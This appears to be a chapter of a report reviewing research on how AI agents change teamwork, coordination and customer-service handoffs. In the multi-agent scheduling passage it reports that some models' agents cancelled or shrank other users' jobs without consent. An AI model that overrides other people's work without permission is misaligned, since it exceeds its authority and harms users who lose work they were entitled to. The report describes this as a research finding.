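Software companies seem to have had related problems. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) cites a Google survey of about 39,000 professionals, 75% of whom felt more productive with AI. Yet each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% less software delivered and a 7.2% fall in the stability of releases. In another data set of more than 10,000 developers, people wrote more code, but their companies didn't deliver measurably faster. These correlations are consistent with a bottleneck after the code is written, but they can't show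 that there was one. They also date from 2024 and 2025, and coding agents have improved greatly since then.

### A better player and a worse team

A new member can also disrupt work that people do side by side, with no reviewer involved. Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025), in *Super Mario Meets AI*, studied this with a Nintendo game in which players run around collecting ingredients for a recipe. The researchers used the game's built-in automated player as the AI teammate.

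In *When AI Teammates Come on Board* (Harvard Business Review, 2024), Kogut describes an experiment with 110 teams of two. Each pair of teams shared a screen and formed a small "firm", whose four players had to avoid running into each other. Everyone first played alone so the researchers could measure their skill. The teams then played six one-minute rounds. An automated player then replaced one member of some teams for six more rounds.

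In the first round after an automated player replaced one of a team's two members, these teams collected 8% fewer ingredients than teams that had kept both members. Playing alone, the automated player averaged 7.5 ingredients per round, compared with 6.4 for people, and only 3% of people did better. If these solo scores simply added up, replacing an average member with the automated player would have raised a team's total by about 9%.

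According to Columbia Business School, people became worse at anticipating one another's movements and bumped into each other more. All-human teams that shared a screen with a team that had a new member also did worse in that first round. Kogut says their drop contributed equally to the firm's loss, so a manager who looked only at the team with the new member would have missed half of it.

Any change of teammate can upset a routine. To separate this effect from that of automation, Perkowski, Dell'Acqua and Kogut planned to give some teams a new human member instead of an automated one (*Pre-Analysis Plan for "AI, Organizations, and Tacit Knowledge"*, 2019). Kogut told Harvard Business Review that the disruption spread to the neighboring team only when the new player was automated.

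The loss halved over the next four rounds and had disappeared by the last. It was concentrated in teams of low and medium skill, while highly skilled teams collected slightly more after gaining an automated player. Kogut therefore suggests that companies introduce AI to their most skilled workers first. In Dropbox's *What happens when AI joins your team?* (2025), Dell'Acqua describes the dip as an adjustment cost and thinks scores might eventually exceed their old level.

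Six rounds is only six minutes of play. Office routines take longer to form, so the adjustment could take longer too. A team may even have to adjust repeatedly if each update changes how its agent behaves. On the other hand, the automated player wasn't a language model. Nobody could ask it where it was going or tell it to stay on the left, while the conference agent could respond to both requests. Ruth therefore can't use the size of the drop to predict what will happen with her agent. But the experiment does show that how well a member works alone can be a poor guide to what it adds to a team.

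### Two hours less email

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), a trial of Microsoft's AI with 7,137 knowledge workers in 66 firms, found a clear benefit to individuals and little sign of wider change. The researchers randomly chose who would get a generative AI tool inside the programs people already used for email, meetings and writing.

In the second half of the six-month trial, workers who used the tool (80% of those with access) spent two fewer hours on email each week and worked less outside regular hours. The researchers detected no change in how much work people did or in the mix of their tasks.

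This isn't evidence of harm. Two hours a week and quieter evenings are worth having even if a company's output stays the same, and there may have been changes too small to detect. But multiplying two hours by the number of employees would have overestimated the extra output.

A likely reason is that the trial gave the tool to individuals. Olek can change how he answers email without asking anyone, but he can't drop the weekly meeting or hand the speaker list to Hanne in a new form unless his colleagues agree. At Procter & Gamble, individuals with AI matched two-person teams without it, so AI can bring larger gains on the right tasks. An agent that sends the emails itself might change people's tasks more than this tool did, for better or worse.

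### A separate agent for every user

If Olek, Hanne and Joon each had a private agent, all three agents would need the same budget, the same rooms and the same hours of Marta's attention. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested arrangements like this in 77 simulated scenarios. In each, they compared a team of agents, each serving one simulated user, with a single coordinating agent that received everyone's requests.

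In one group of scenarios, between 4 and 16 users each gave an agent a list of computing jobs to run overnight. All the jobs shared one budget of tokens, the units of text suppliers use to meter language models. In one scenario, four users' jobs needed a total of 288 million tokens, but the budget was 100 million. The users explained their deadlines and what would happen if a job didn't finish, and the agents had to work out which jobs mattered most. The score was the value of the finished jobs as a share of the best possible total.

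With Claude Opus 5, the coordinating agent reached 64% of the best outcome, agents that could message each other reached 30%, and agents that couldn't communicate reached 7%. Low-scoring teams often used tokens on jobs that never finished. In larger teams, many agents did nothing. With GPT-5.6 Sol, 82% of the agents in teams of four acted at least once, but only 25% did in teams of sixteen.

GPT and Qwen models went further and cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. Even a measure of the whole group's output can therefore hide the harm to a user whose job was cancelled by a colleague's agent.

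The researchers improved the teams' results by adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own. When they told the lead to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight even beat the coordinating agent.

Another group of scenarios resembled the reviewer's queue. Four users each wanted a software fix accepted before a release, but the automatic tests couldn't get through every fix in time. Opus 5 teams achieved 81% of the best possible value, and the coordinating agent achieved 92%. The coordinating agent almost always put more valuable fixes first, while the teams put the more valuable fix first in fewer than half of the pairs of fixes they completed.

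Agents could also finish too quickly. In scenarios about group meals and trips, one user had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the request, but the message was in its context at the time of ordering in only 47% to 67% of cases. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed attempts with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73% of these reruns honoured the request, compared with 46% of reruns without the rule.

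The clinic scenarios began with a full calendar. Urgent patients called during the morning, and each had an agent that tried to book them an appointment. To succeed, the agents had to book the urgent patient before a deadline and find a new time for the routine patient who lost a place. Opus 5 teams succeeded in 70.5% of cases, and the coordinating agent succeeded in 84.3%.

Lack of information was only part of the problem. In some scenarios, the facts that made a case urgent arrived over several calls, and at least one agent had all of them by the end for 80% of the patients the Opus 5 teams missed. The agents often booked an appointment on a later day to avoid moving a routine patient. Opus 5 teams that couldn't send messages did better than those that could, by 81.0% to 69.5% on the runs that both completed. The agents that couldn't send messages could still read and write shared patient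 notes, which may have given them enough information.

The researchers then gave every agent three instructions: don't offer an urgent patient an alternative to a same-day visit, act on relevant information even if it comes from another caller, and make the booking before the call ends. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3%. The first instruction probably accounted for most of the improvement, since other sets that included it worked almost as well for Opus 5. The new rate is higher than the coordinating agent's 84.3%, but that figure comes from runs without the added instructions, so the comparison overstates the advantage.

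No live patients or employees took part in these tests. The results show that agents can each serve a user competently and still produce a poor result for the group, and that a clear procedure can sometimes fix this. They don't show how often such poor results would occur in a clinic with a receptionist, who might notice that two agents are requesting the same appointment and call one of the patients. People could also make the problem worse by telling their agents to exaggerate their urgency. The scores also didn't include the time people would spend reading the agents' messages or dealing with a moved appointment.

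A coordinating agent isn't always possible either. It has to see everyone's requests, which colleagues may not want, and someone has to give it the authority to decide between competing claims. The conference team may find it easier to write down which expenses come first and have every agent follow that list.

### Outdated organisations

Some writers mainly blame the way companies work. In *The Organizational AI Gap*, Mollick (2026) reports hearing from executives at firms that adopted AI aggressively that, in almost every company, a few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive. These teams finish projects that used to take dozens of people months, but they intrude on the work of the legal, marketing, engineering and sales departments. This has led to political infighting rather than a boom across the company.

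Mollick blames AI labs as well as companies. He calls AI a "single-player technology" because labs have built systems for one person who works with one AI or directs many agents. According to Neely (2026), in *Ten thousand AI accounts is not an AI strategy*, Mollick also argues that one capable person can use AI to cut costs without anyone else changing how they work. To do more and better work with the same people, he argues, a company needs coordination, agreed roles and new processes, which most companies haven't built for AI.

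Mollick was more critical of companies in a piece for The Economist. According to Microsoft's *AI at work redesign first then AI just works*, he argued that the main bottleneck is cautious governance and the habit of fitting AI into existing structures. Microsoft sells AI to companies, so it has an interest in this argument, but the history of electrification partly supports it. Dell'Acqua told Dropbox that American manufacturers took 30 years to reorganise production around electricity. At first they just replaced steam with electric power, which brought some advantages, and they restructured the whole process only later.

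If the reviewer in the queue example reads every biography only because a printer once misspelled a sponsor's name, Ruth can drop the check and eliminate the two-hour wait. But if the reviewer finds a serious error in one text out of twenty, dropping the check saves waiting time but adds rework, some of it after the programme has gone to print. A company has to know what a check catches before it can tell whether the check is outdated. The same is true of the legal department's review, which a fast team of three has bypassed. Mollick's evidence comes from what executives say, and no controlled comparison supports either the hundredfold gains or the losses in other departments.

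A formal model by Liang suggests how much can depend on reorganising. In it, $n$ people, each with AI agents, share a task of size $E$. The time to finish is

$$T(n) = \frac{cE}{n} + \beta n + \gamma \tau n$$

The first term is the work that people still have to do, such as giving instructions and checking results. It shrinks as more people share it, and better agents reduce the effort $c$ needed per unit of work. The second term is the time people need to keep their plans consistent, with $\beta$ as the cost per person. The third is the time needed to fit everyone's output together. It grows with $\tau$, the number of times more output each person produces with AI, and $\gamma$ sets how costly that fitting together is. The best team size is

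$$n^* = \sqrt{\frac{cE}{\beta + \gamma\tau}}$$

Better agents reduce the fraction's numerator and increase its denominator, so the best team gets smaller. Liang uses a task of size 5,000 and sets $\beta$ to 0.5. Without AI, $c$ is 1 and $\gamma$ is 0. With the strongest agents, $c$ is 0.1, $\gamma$ is 0.1 and $\tau$ is 10. The last row below applies the same formula to a company that gets the agents but keeps its old team.

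| | No AI | Agents that multiply output by ten |
|---|---|---|
| Best team size | 100 | 18 |
| Finishing time at the best size | 100 | 55 |
| Finishing time with 100 people | 100 | 155 |

A company that reorganises into a team of 18 finishes in about half the time, while one that changes nothing takes 50% longer than it did without AI. This supports Mollick's view, since both cases use the same agents and only the organisation differs. It equally supports the worry that faster individual work can slow the whole, because most companies will start with their existing team.

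The slowdown depends on assuming that ten times the output is ten times as hard to combine. If the agents also made their work easier to combine, so that $\gamma\tau$ stayed at 0.1, the unchanged team of 100 would finish in 65 units of time, faster than without AI. As with the reviewer's queue, the result depends largely on whether the agent helps with the work that follows its own. The best team would still be smaller, at about 29 people, because there would be less human work to share.

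Liang chose these numbers for illustration and didn't fit them to data from real companies. The model also keeps the task the same size. If the task were 30 times as large, a team of 100 would again be the right size with the strongest agents and the original assumptions, and the larger task would take three times as long as the old one did without AI. Mollick hopes for this kind of expansion, but some tasks have no use for it, such as writing the biographies for a two-day conference of 120 people.

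## Group work: how an AI member changes the way people treat each other

An agent also affects how colleagues deal with each other, which is harder to measure than the hours a team loses to checking, waiting and rework. Suppose Joon is ordering lunch for a conference and wants to know how many vegetarians came last year. Before the team had an agent, he would have asked Olek, who might have mentioned that two of this year's speakers are vegan. Now Joon asks the agent and gets the right number in three seconds. Neither man loses any time, but because they haven't spoken, Joon doesn't hear about the two vegans and orders nothing for them.

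An agent can also change how group members treat each other by taking up speaking turns, introducing words that the others begin to use, and making people less sure which of them is responsible for the result.

### Questions, words and responsibility

Some of the best evidence on questions like Joon's comes from everyday life. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. Most participants (84.4%) named productivity as their most frequent use of AI.

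Those who stopped using AI for two weeks became less lonely than those who stopped for a day. They also met more people in person and spent more time socialising. In written answers, participants said they had asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI. The estimated effect on loneliness was modest (β = −0.10) but persisted two weeks after people resumed using AI (β = −0.16). Participants knew what they were giving up, and some may have changed other habits at the same time.

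The evidence from offices is weaker. *AI can weaken relationships between people* (Werdmuller, 2026) discusses a survey of more than a thousand desk workers in 20 industries. The more people turned to AI instead of a teammate, the less they trusted each other and the worse they coordinated, with a drop of at least 20% in both. The survey can't show which came first, since someone who doesn't trust a colleague has a good reason to ask the AI instead.

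Asking the agent also spares Olek an interruption, and most such questions probably aren't worth one. The agent could keep the two men in touch by adding a line to its answer, such as "Olek has this year's speakers' requirements."

An agent's choice of words can spread too. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2026) reports two randomised experiments in which exposure to an AI changed the language people shared with each other, what they paid attention to, how similarly they understood the task, and how cohesive the group was. In one such experiment, described in *AI's Social Forcefield* (2024), teams worked for 40 minutes with a voice-only assistant. The assistant was helpful for some teams and wrong for others, and its voice was either human or robotic.

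Riedl and colleagues found that people picked up language from AI assistants of different quality, not only from those that helped them. The spillover also appeared across different tasks and settings, and they concluded that mere exposure probably drives it.

A shared vocabulary often helps people be brief, but it can also hide misunderstandings. Suppose the agent starts calling Friday's reception "the gala", and within a week everyone does. Marta budgets for a seated dinner, while Joon orders snacks. If they had kept using their own words, one of them might have noticed that they were planning different events.

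An agent can also leave people unsure who is responsible, as the Google teams found when their agent reacted to a request for help. The organisation-chart experiment suggested that calling an AI an employee can have a similar effect in companies that already list agents as staff. Fortune reports that nearly a third of managers in the United States, Canada and the European Union framed AI as a teammate or employee.

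### The most talkative member

Suppose each of the six organisers writes ten messages a day and the agent writes forty. Joon then has ninety messages from others to read, and 44% of them come from the agent. If he has time to answer only a few, some of the replies that used to go to colleagues will probably go to the agent.

Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, studied this in an experiment with 80 undergraduates, published as *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (Nixon et al., July 2026). SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026) describes the task and the main results. Each group had about 18 minutes in a text chat to decide whether to send a rescue team up a mountain for a stranded climber, with a storm on the way. Halfway through, the groups learned that the climber had ignored weather warnings and hadn't registered a route. Seventeen groups had three students.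 The other sixteen had two students and an AI called "Clever Lamarr", which had instructions to act as a peer rather than a helpful chatbot.

The researchers used software that compares the content of messages. "Responsivity" measures how far a person picks up on what teammates have written, and "social impact" measures how far teammates pick up on what that person has written. Other scores measure how much new information a message adds and how much meaning it contains.

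In all sixteen groups, the AI talked more than either student, but its messages contained less new information and less substance than theirs. Students in those groups scored about a third lower on responsivity and social impact than students in all-human groups.

| Average per student | All-human groups | Groups with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Responsivity | 0.098 | 0.065 |
| Social impact | 0.099 | 0.068 |
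| Sense of belonging | 5.27 | 4.58 |

The students with an AI teammate also felt that voice and influence were less equally shared. That difference was statistically significant, while the difference in belonging was borderline. The students' messages were as coherent and informative as those in all-human groups, so they hadn't stopped contributing ideas. The AI's responsivity and social impact were also similar to the students'. It seems the students responded to the AI but responded less to each other.

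Students felt less valued in groups where the AI took up more of the conversation, with a correlation of −0.52. That figure is very uncertain because there were only sixteen groups, and if each counts as one observation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.81 to −0.03. The researchers also didn't vary how much the AI talked, so it may have talked more in groups where the students were already quiet.

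A more basic problem is that the groups with an AI had two students instead of three, which left only one pair of people who could respond to each other instead of three. The comparison therefore shows what happens when an AI replaces a person. The conference agent joined six people and replaced nobody, so a closer test would compare groups of three students with and without an added AI.

The AI was also weak. Graffius (2026), in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*, points out that the AI ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a limit of 50 tokens per message, or roughly 35 to 40 words. That limit may partly explain why its messages contained so little. Graffius concludes that the experiment shows the harm done by one talkative persona with little to add, and that a different AI might avoid it. Current models differ a lot as teammates. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates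 with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon scored 82.2 on a test of teamwork, while the much cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 51.7.

Graffius also notes that the groups with an AI included only three men, and that the study had no strong measure of decision quality. A group can make a good decision without its members feeling close, so the study doesn't show that the AI made the rescue plans worse.

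The researchers found no sign that the gap between the two kinds of group grew or shrank during the session, and concluded that the negative social effect is immediate. But 33 groups are too few to reveal a small change, and 18 minutes is too short to show whether people would have learned to talk to each other despite the AI.

People also talked less when an AI joined them in a physical task. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), each team member had a separate role, and in some teams an AI was the "ThrustPilot". Teams with the AI spoke less often and more briefly than all-human teams, even though the AI spoke more often and for longer than the people. The all-human teams also talked more than the teams with an AI as the task became harder, when members most need to know what the others are doing.

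The researchers suggest that the reduced communication may have contributed to the AI teams' lower performance. Or people may have said less because the task was going badly. The rules about who could speak and when significantly affected how the teams communicated, so some of the effect may depend on how a team sets up its conversations.

### Five weeks with an AI teammate

It takes more than one session to see how people adjust to an AI member. Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Out of sync*, followed 48 students in 17 teams through weekly sessions, each with about ten minutes of chat. Every team had an AI teammate called Alex Ivy, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. It kept the same role throughout but didn't remember individual students from week to week.

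In nine teams, Alex Ivy was a "Cognitive Agent" that challenged quick agreement. It asked "what if" questions and brought up people affected by the decision whom the group hadn't mentioned. In the other eight, it was a "Supportive Agent" that invited quiet members to speak and pointed out when the group had overlooked someone's contribution. The Supportive Agent was told not to propose solutions or judge ideas.

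Alex Ivy could join the conversation without a student addressing it. A separate component, the action manager, monitored the chat for certain conditions, such as a group agreeing too quickly or a member falling silent. When it detected one, it notified the agent, which wrote a message suited to that condition. The system limited the agent to about 30% of turns so that it wouldn't crowd out the students, though an equal share among three students and an agent would be 25%.

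Students rated the Supportive Agent less helpful than the Cognitive Agent in every session, which is unsurprising because the Supportive Agent isn't allowed to suggest anything. The difference was large, at about 1.6 standard deviations, but the estimate is imprecise because there were few teams (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 2.7).

Yet teams with the Supportive Agent came to rate their own collaboration more highly. After each session, students answered three questions about whether members had combined different ideas, built on each other's ideas and dealt with disagreements. Supportive-Agent teams began with lower ratings than Cognitive-Agent teams and ended with higher ones. To check whether chance could explain this crossover, the researchers randomly shuffled the agent labels among the 17 teams 10,000 times. Only about 1.5% of the shuffles produced a difference in trend as large as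 the real one. The number of positive words in students' recorded spoken reflections showed the same crossover.

The agent may have slowly done what its designers intended, so that students learned to bring in quiet colleagues themselves. Or the teams may have bonded over an irritating teammate. In their recordings, students called the Supportive Agent an "annoying cheerleader" and a "yes-man", and the teams that found it least helpful tended to improve most (r = 0.64). Nixon and colleagues can't separate these explanations with 17 teams. A company that wants people to include each other would need a good supportive agent if the first explanation is right, but any annoying agent might have the same effect if the second is.

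The crossover is also less certain than it looks from its p-value. The researchers tested the pattern in the same data where they had noticed it, so they call their tests robustness checks rather than confirmation. They used only sessions one, two, four and five, leaving out the third because of a technical fault and the sixth because its task instructions were much longer. They also revised both agents after the first session, when the instructor's feedback suggested that Alex Ivy contributed too little. If the original limits had held back the Supportive Agent more than the other agent, the revision could explain part of its teams' rise.

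Every team worked with an AI, so the study compares two kinds of agent but can't show whether either was better for the students than no agent.

From week to week, students rated the agent as more helpful in sessions when it wrote more. The trust in AI they had reported beforehand made no difference to their ratings. Developers who adjust an agent to earn higher ratings may end up with one that talks more, but in the mountain-rescue experiment students felt less valued when the AI took up more of the conversation.

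The students also expressed less agreement and used less social language when replying to the agent than when replying to each other, though they were somewhat warmer towards the Supportive Agent than towards the Cognitive one. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), a study of people and AI writing advertisements together, notes that an AI doesn't need "social maintenance". Talking only about the task may therefore be efficient with an AI. Between people, the same paper notes, personal talk builds trust and helps members anticipate each other's needs.

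### AI members that nobody announced

An agent's tone can affect a group even when people don't know an AI is present. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) recruited 905 people online for ten-minute text chats in groups of three. Some groups were all human, while others included one or two AIs. All members appeared as Kevin, Stuart or Bob, and the researchers revealed the AIs only at the end.

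The groups ranked items for surviving a plane crash in the cold, discussed an ethical dilemma about self-driving cars, or wrote something creative. Each AI had either a supportive persona, which encouraged people and looked for agreement, or a contrarian one, which questioned and disagreed.

People were poor at telling which teammates were AIs. Contrarian AIs lowered psychological safety, the belief that members can take risks, such as admitting a mistake or disagreeing, without the group holding it against them. They also lowered discussion quality, as rated by outsiders. Supportive AIs improved discussion quality and had no effect on psychological safety. These effects remained after the researchers controlled for how well each person could spot an AI.

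This does not necessarily conflict with *Out of sync*, where students preferred the agent that challenged them. That agent mostly asked questions when a group was agreeing too fast, and students knew it was an AI with a job to do. A stranger called Stuart who keeps disagreeing is more likely to seem hostile. The two studies also measured different things, and a person can find an objection useful but still become more reluctant to speak.

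Yan and colleagues didn't test groups that knew from the start which member was the AI, so their results can't show whether a label would weaken the effect. The results do suggest that a developer who sets an agent's tone influences how safe people feel with each other. If the conference agent questions every idea in the chat, Hanne may stop offering ideas, even though no colleague has ever criticised hers.

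### The experiment at Procter & Gamble

The best-known evidence on AI in teamwork comes from *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026). Between May and July 2024, the researchers ran one-day online workshops at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. Employees from research and development (R&D) and the commercial side developed product, packaging or marketing ideas for real problems in their own business units, such as baby care or grooming. The company would present the best proposals to the heads of those units.

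The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in a pair, with or without AI. Each pair had one person from R&D and one from the commercial side.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 154 people | 155 people |
| Working in pairs | 230 people (115 pairs) | 252 people (126 pairs) |

The AI was a chat tool based on GPT-4, and people who had it received an hour of training. The pairs met by video call on Microsoft Teams, where one member shared a screen and submitted the proposal for both. Several independent evaluators assessed the proposals.

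People who worked alone with AI produced proposals about as good as those of pairs without it. Without AI, R&D people tended to propose technical solutions and commercial people tended to propose commercial ones, but with it, both groups' proposals were more balanced. Companies normally rely on a colleague from the other department for that balance.

The gain came mainly from better ideas. AI didn't make people much better at choosing among their ideas, so human judgment still mattered at that stage.

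Participants who used AI also reported more positive emotions and fewer negative ones than those who worked alone without it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues conclude that AI can provide part of the social and motivational benefit of a human teammate, but this may overstate the result. Employees had signed up for the workshop as part of a programme to learn about generative AI, so those who received the tool and an hour's training may have been pleased to get what they came for, and the others may have been a little disappointed. A chat tool can also make a long working day more enjoyable without giving people anything like a relationship with a colleague.

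### Consulting an AI or giving it a seat

The way the AI took part is a more likely reason for the much more favourable Procter & Gamble results than a newer model. That study used GPT-4, which was older than the models in the student experiments.

| Study | How the AI took part | What the researchers compared | Main outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* | A peer in the chat | Two people and an AI, or three people | Response to each other, belonging |
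| Nixon and colleagues, *Out of sync* | A peer that spoke when triggered | Teams with a challenging or a supportive AI | Helpfulness of the AI, perceived collaboration |
| Yan and colleagues | An unannounced peer | Three people, or one or two people with AIs | Psychological safety, quality of discussion |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | A tool that answered prompts | One or two people, with or without AI | Quality and balance of proposals, emotions |

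At Procter & Gamble, the AI wrote only when one of the pair asked it something, so the two people decided how much to use it and how long to talk without it. Clever Lamarr was a member of the group and competed with the students for turns. It also took the place of a third student, just as the automated player in the Super Mario experiment replaced a person, whereas the Procter & Gamble pairs who received AI kept both members.

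The tasks also differed in how well they suited the AI. Developing a product idea benefits from many suggestions, and AI helped most with this at Procter & Gamble. The rescue groups had to weigh values and agree on a decision, which required them to listen to each other.

The studies measured different outcomes, so all the results could be true of the same team. A pair might write a better proposal with AI, enjoy the day more and still respond less to each other's ideas. Dell'Acqua and colleagues asked people how they felt, but a person can feel enthusiastic about the work without feeling that a colleague values them. The researchers transcribed the pairs' conversations, so someone could use the Irvine group's measure of responsivity to check how the pairs responded to each other.

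But consulting an AI can sometimes do harm. In the escape-room experiment, people typed private questions to the agent Ava, and their teammates had to ask what it had said. The pairs at Procter & Gamble shared a screen, so both people could probably see the question and the answer. If Olek and Hanne ask the agent together how to shorten the programme, they can discuss its answer. If they ask separately, each may arrive with a finished version and not know why the other's is different.

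The conference agent is a member of the chat, but Ruth could make it behave more like a tool in discussions where people need to hear each other, such as the choice of an opening speaker. There it would answer only when asked, but it would still speak up about a missed deadline or the hall's fire limit. Under the earlier rule for when to speak, the agent weighs the benefit of a message against the readers' time. It would then also have to consider the reply a colleague might have written if the agent had stayed silent.

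The Procter & Gamble result could also lead a company to stop forming pairs. If one person with AI does as well as two people without it, a manager might reasonably give the second person other work, and the proposals might be just as good. But the R&D and commercial employees would have one less reason to talk to each other. A one-day experiment can't show how well they would work together a year later on a problem that neither could solve alone, even with AI.

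## Customer service: passing a case from the AI to a person

The employees at Procter & Gamble decided for themselves when to consult the AI. In customer service, the AI usually talks to the customer first, and an employee joins only if the AI can't finish the case. The employee then has to build on what the AI has done, with a customer who already has an opinion of the AI.

A handoff is the transfer of a case, with its history and the responsibility for it, from one party to another. An escalation is a handoff from an AI to a person, made because the AI has failed, may fail or lacks the authority to act.

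### A refund that was 55 yuan short

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a customer service chat from Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping site. The customer had paid 653 yuan for an order and got only 598 back. An AI handled the first three exchanges and a person handled the rest.

Taobao's software sent standard issues to the AI and everything else straight to a person. This case looked like a routine refund, so it went to the AI. But customers asking about the same topic can expect different things. Someone who asks when a refund will arrive wants a date, while someone who has found it 55 yuan short wants a person or a program to check the sum. The sorting should also account for how busy the workers are. Each AI chat on Taobao had a designated worker who supervised it and remained responsible for the outcome, and workers had about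 three chats open at a time. If a doubtful case goes to the AI because the worker is busy, it may come back when the worker is just as busy and the customer is less patient.

The AI system then used order records and earlier chats to identify the issue, asked follow-up questions, and proposed a solution from the company's standard procedures. It first asked whether the customer wanted to know why the transaction had closed. The customer said no and gave the two amounts, and the AI apologised. When the customer sent a screenshot, the AI answered that the refund had gone through and there was no issue. This was true of the refund on record, but the customer was asking about the missing 55 yuan. To be useful, the AI needed to know that this customer would judge the chat by whether the money arrived.

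Two programs monitored the AI's chats for signs of failure. One checked the customer's wording for frustration, and the other checked for requests the AI could no longer handle. Workers could also take over whenever they thought it necessary. In the refund chat, the customer's annoyance had reached only 2 on a scale from 1 (neutral) to 5 (severe) when the worker stepped in. If the AI has data on how long customers are waiting for a person, it can escalate earlier on busy days, since a customer who is slightly annoyed now may be furious after ten minutes in a queue.

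A good handoff includes the problem, the steps the AI has tried, any promises it has made and the customer's mood. Here, the note to the worker could have read: "Paid 653, received 598, wants the missing 55. Main refund confirmed, separate fees not checked. No promises made. Slightly annoyed after being told there was no issue."

Each part of the handoff note prevents a different mistake. A worker who isn't told the problem has to ask for it again, and one who isn't told which steps were tried may repeat the check that just annoyed the customer. If the AI promised the money by tonight, a worker who doesn't know this could break the promise. Knowing the customer's mood helps the worker decide whether to apologize first or go straight to the answer. The note also has to be short, because the worker has other customers waiting. The customer should be told that a person has taken over and has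 read the case, so that both know what information they share.

In the actual chat, the worker asked the customer to wait and then to confirm the order number. The worker then found and refunded a service fee that the refund request had left out, which delighted the customer. The AI had followed its procedure correctly, but the procedure covered only the requested refund. Unless someone adds a check for separate fees, the next customer with this problem will need a worker too.

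### The Taobao experiment

Alibaba built this system in May 2024 and tested it that August with 647 customer service workers, who worked remotely and were paid per chat. For the first two weeks, everyone worked without it. From 15 to 31 August, 302 randomly chosen workers supervised the AI in the chats it could handle and handled their other chats themselves. The remaining 345 kept working without the AI. The researchers compared how each group's results changed between the two periods.

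The data cover 680,676 chats. Under 10% of Taobao's chats were eligible for the AI at the time, and 5.8% of those in the data were. The average chat lasted just under eight minutes. Customers rated 17% of the chats on a scale from one to five. After 43% of chats, the customer contacted Taobao about the same issue again within seven days, which suggests the chat hadn't solved it.

The table shows how the AI affected each kind of chat. Wang and colleagues estimated the effects on length in logarithms. The table converts these estimates to percentages, so some differ slightly from the figures in the paper's text.

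| | Length of chat | Customer rating | Share of customers who returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats eligible for the AI | −15% | −0.41 | No significant change |
| All other chats | −2% | +0.09 | No significant change |
| All chats together | −3% | No significant change | No significant change |

The AI took no part in the "other" chats, yet they became slightly faster and customers rated them higher. Workers who no longer had to answer every easy chat switched away from these customers less often and spent about six seconds less per chat on other work. There were about sixteen times as many of these chats as AI chats, so the small gain in each offset the large loss in the AI's own. The combined effect, 0.942 × 0.09 − 0.058 × 0.41, is about +0.06. This is close to the paper's estimate for all chats, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

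This is the reverse of the conference team's problem with the biographies, where the agent's output looked good but caused problems for Hanne. At Taobao, the AI's chats looked worse, while customers it never spoke to benefited. Customers with simple questions were worse off, which the average doesn't show.

The finding that customers returned no more often is a little fragile. When the researchers repeated the analysis by the hour instead of by the day, the share who returned after AI-eligible chats rose by a statistically significant 2.5 percentage points.

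### Early and late takeovers

Wang and colleagues then looked at how the AI's chats ended. They matched each of 11,069 chats with a similar one that a worker without AI had handled from the start. They matched the chats on factors including the type of issue, the mood and urgency of the customer's first message, and the worker's past performance.

| How the AI's chat ended | Share of chats | Length | Rating | Share of customers who returned |
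|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert that the request was beyond the AI, then a worker | 44% | +21% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Alert that the customer was frustrated, then a worker | 9% | +50% | −0.93 | +6 points |
| Worker stepped in without an alert | 12% | +10% | −0.52 | −3 points (weak evidence) |
| AI finished alone | 35% | −48% | −0.86 | No significant change |

After a technical failure, people could still fully resolve the case, though it took longer than if they had handled it from the start. After an alert about frustration, the chat took 50% longer, and the customer was still less satisfied and more likely to contact the service again.

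Workers seem to have made less effort in these chats with frustrated customers. They sent 8.9 messages on average after taking over, compared with 10.0 after a technical alert and 9.9 when they had stepped in themselves. According to a language model's scores of the messages, workers also asked for less information, offered weaker solutions and took less initiative, but showed about the same empathy.

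The paper's explanation is learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because they believe nothing they do will make a difference. Pay may also have played a part. Workers earned a bonus for quality on ordinary chats, but on AI-eligible chats they earned a flat rate however well the chat went, and nothing extra for taking longer. This gave them little reason to persist, but it applied to technical failures too, so it can't by itself explain why they tried less hard with frustrated customers.

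Timing probably matters too. Alerts about frustration tended to come late in a chat, when the customer's mood had already worsened. Technical alerts and voluntary takeovers came much earlier, and workers put in similar effort after both. This suggests that workers were discouraged by the state of the chat when they arrived, not because an algorithm had sent them.

The comparison can't prove this, because Alibaba didn't choose at random which chats to escalate or when. Each chat in which the customer became frustrated was matched with one that began the same way but may have gone smoothly. Part of the 0.93-point gap may come from customers who would have become angry with a person too. Workers may also have stepped in mainly where they thought they could help. Alibaba could settle this by making the frustration alert more sensitive for some workers, chosen at random. A more sensitive alert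 would also call workers to chats that would have ended well without them, so the company would have to weigh unneeded interventions against late ones, as an agent does when it decides whether to speak.

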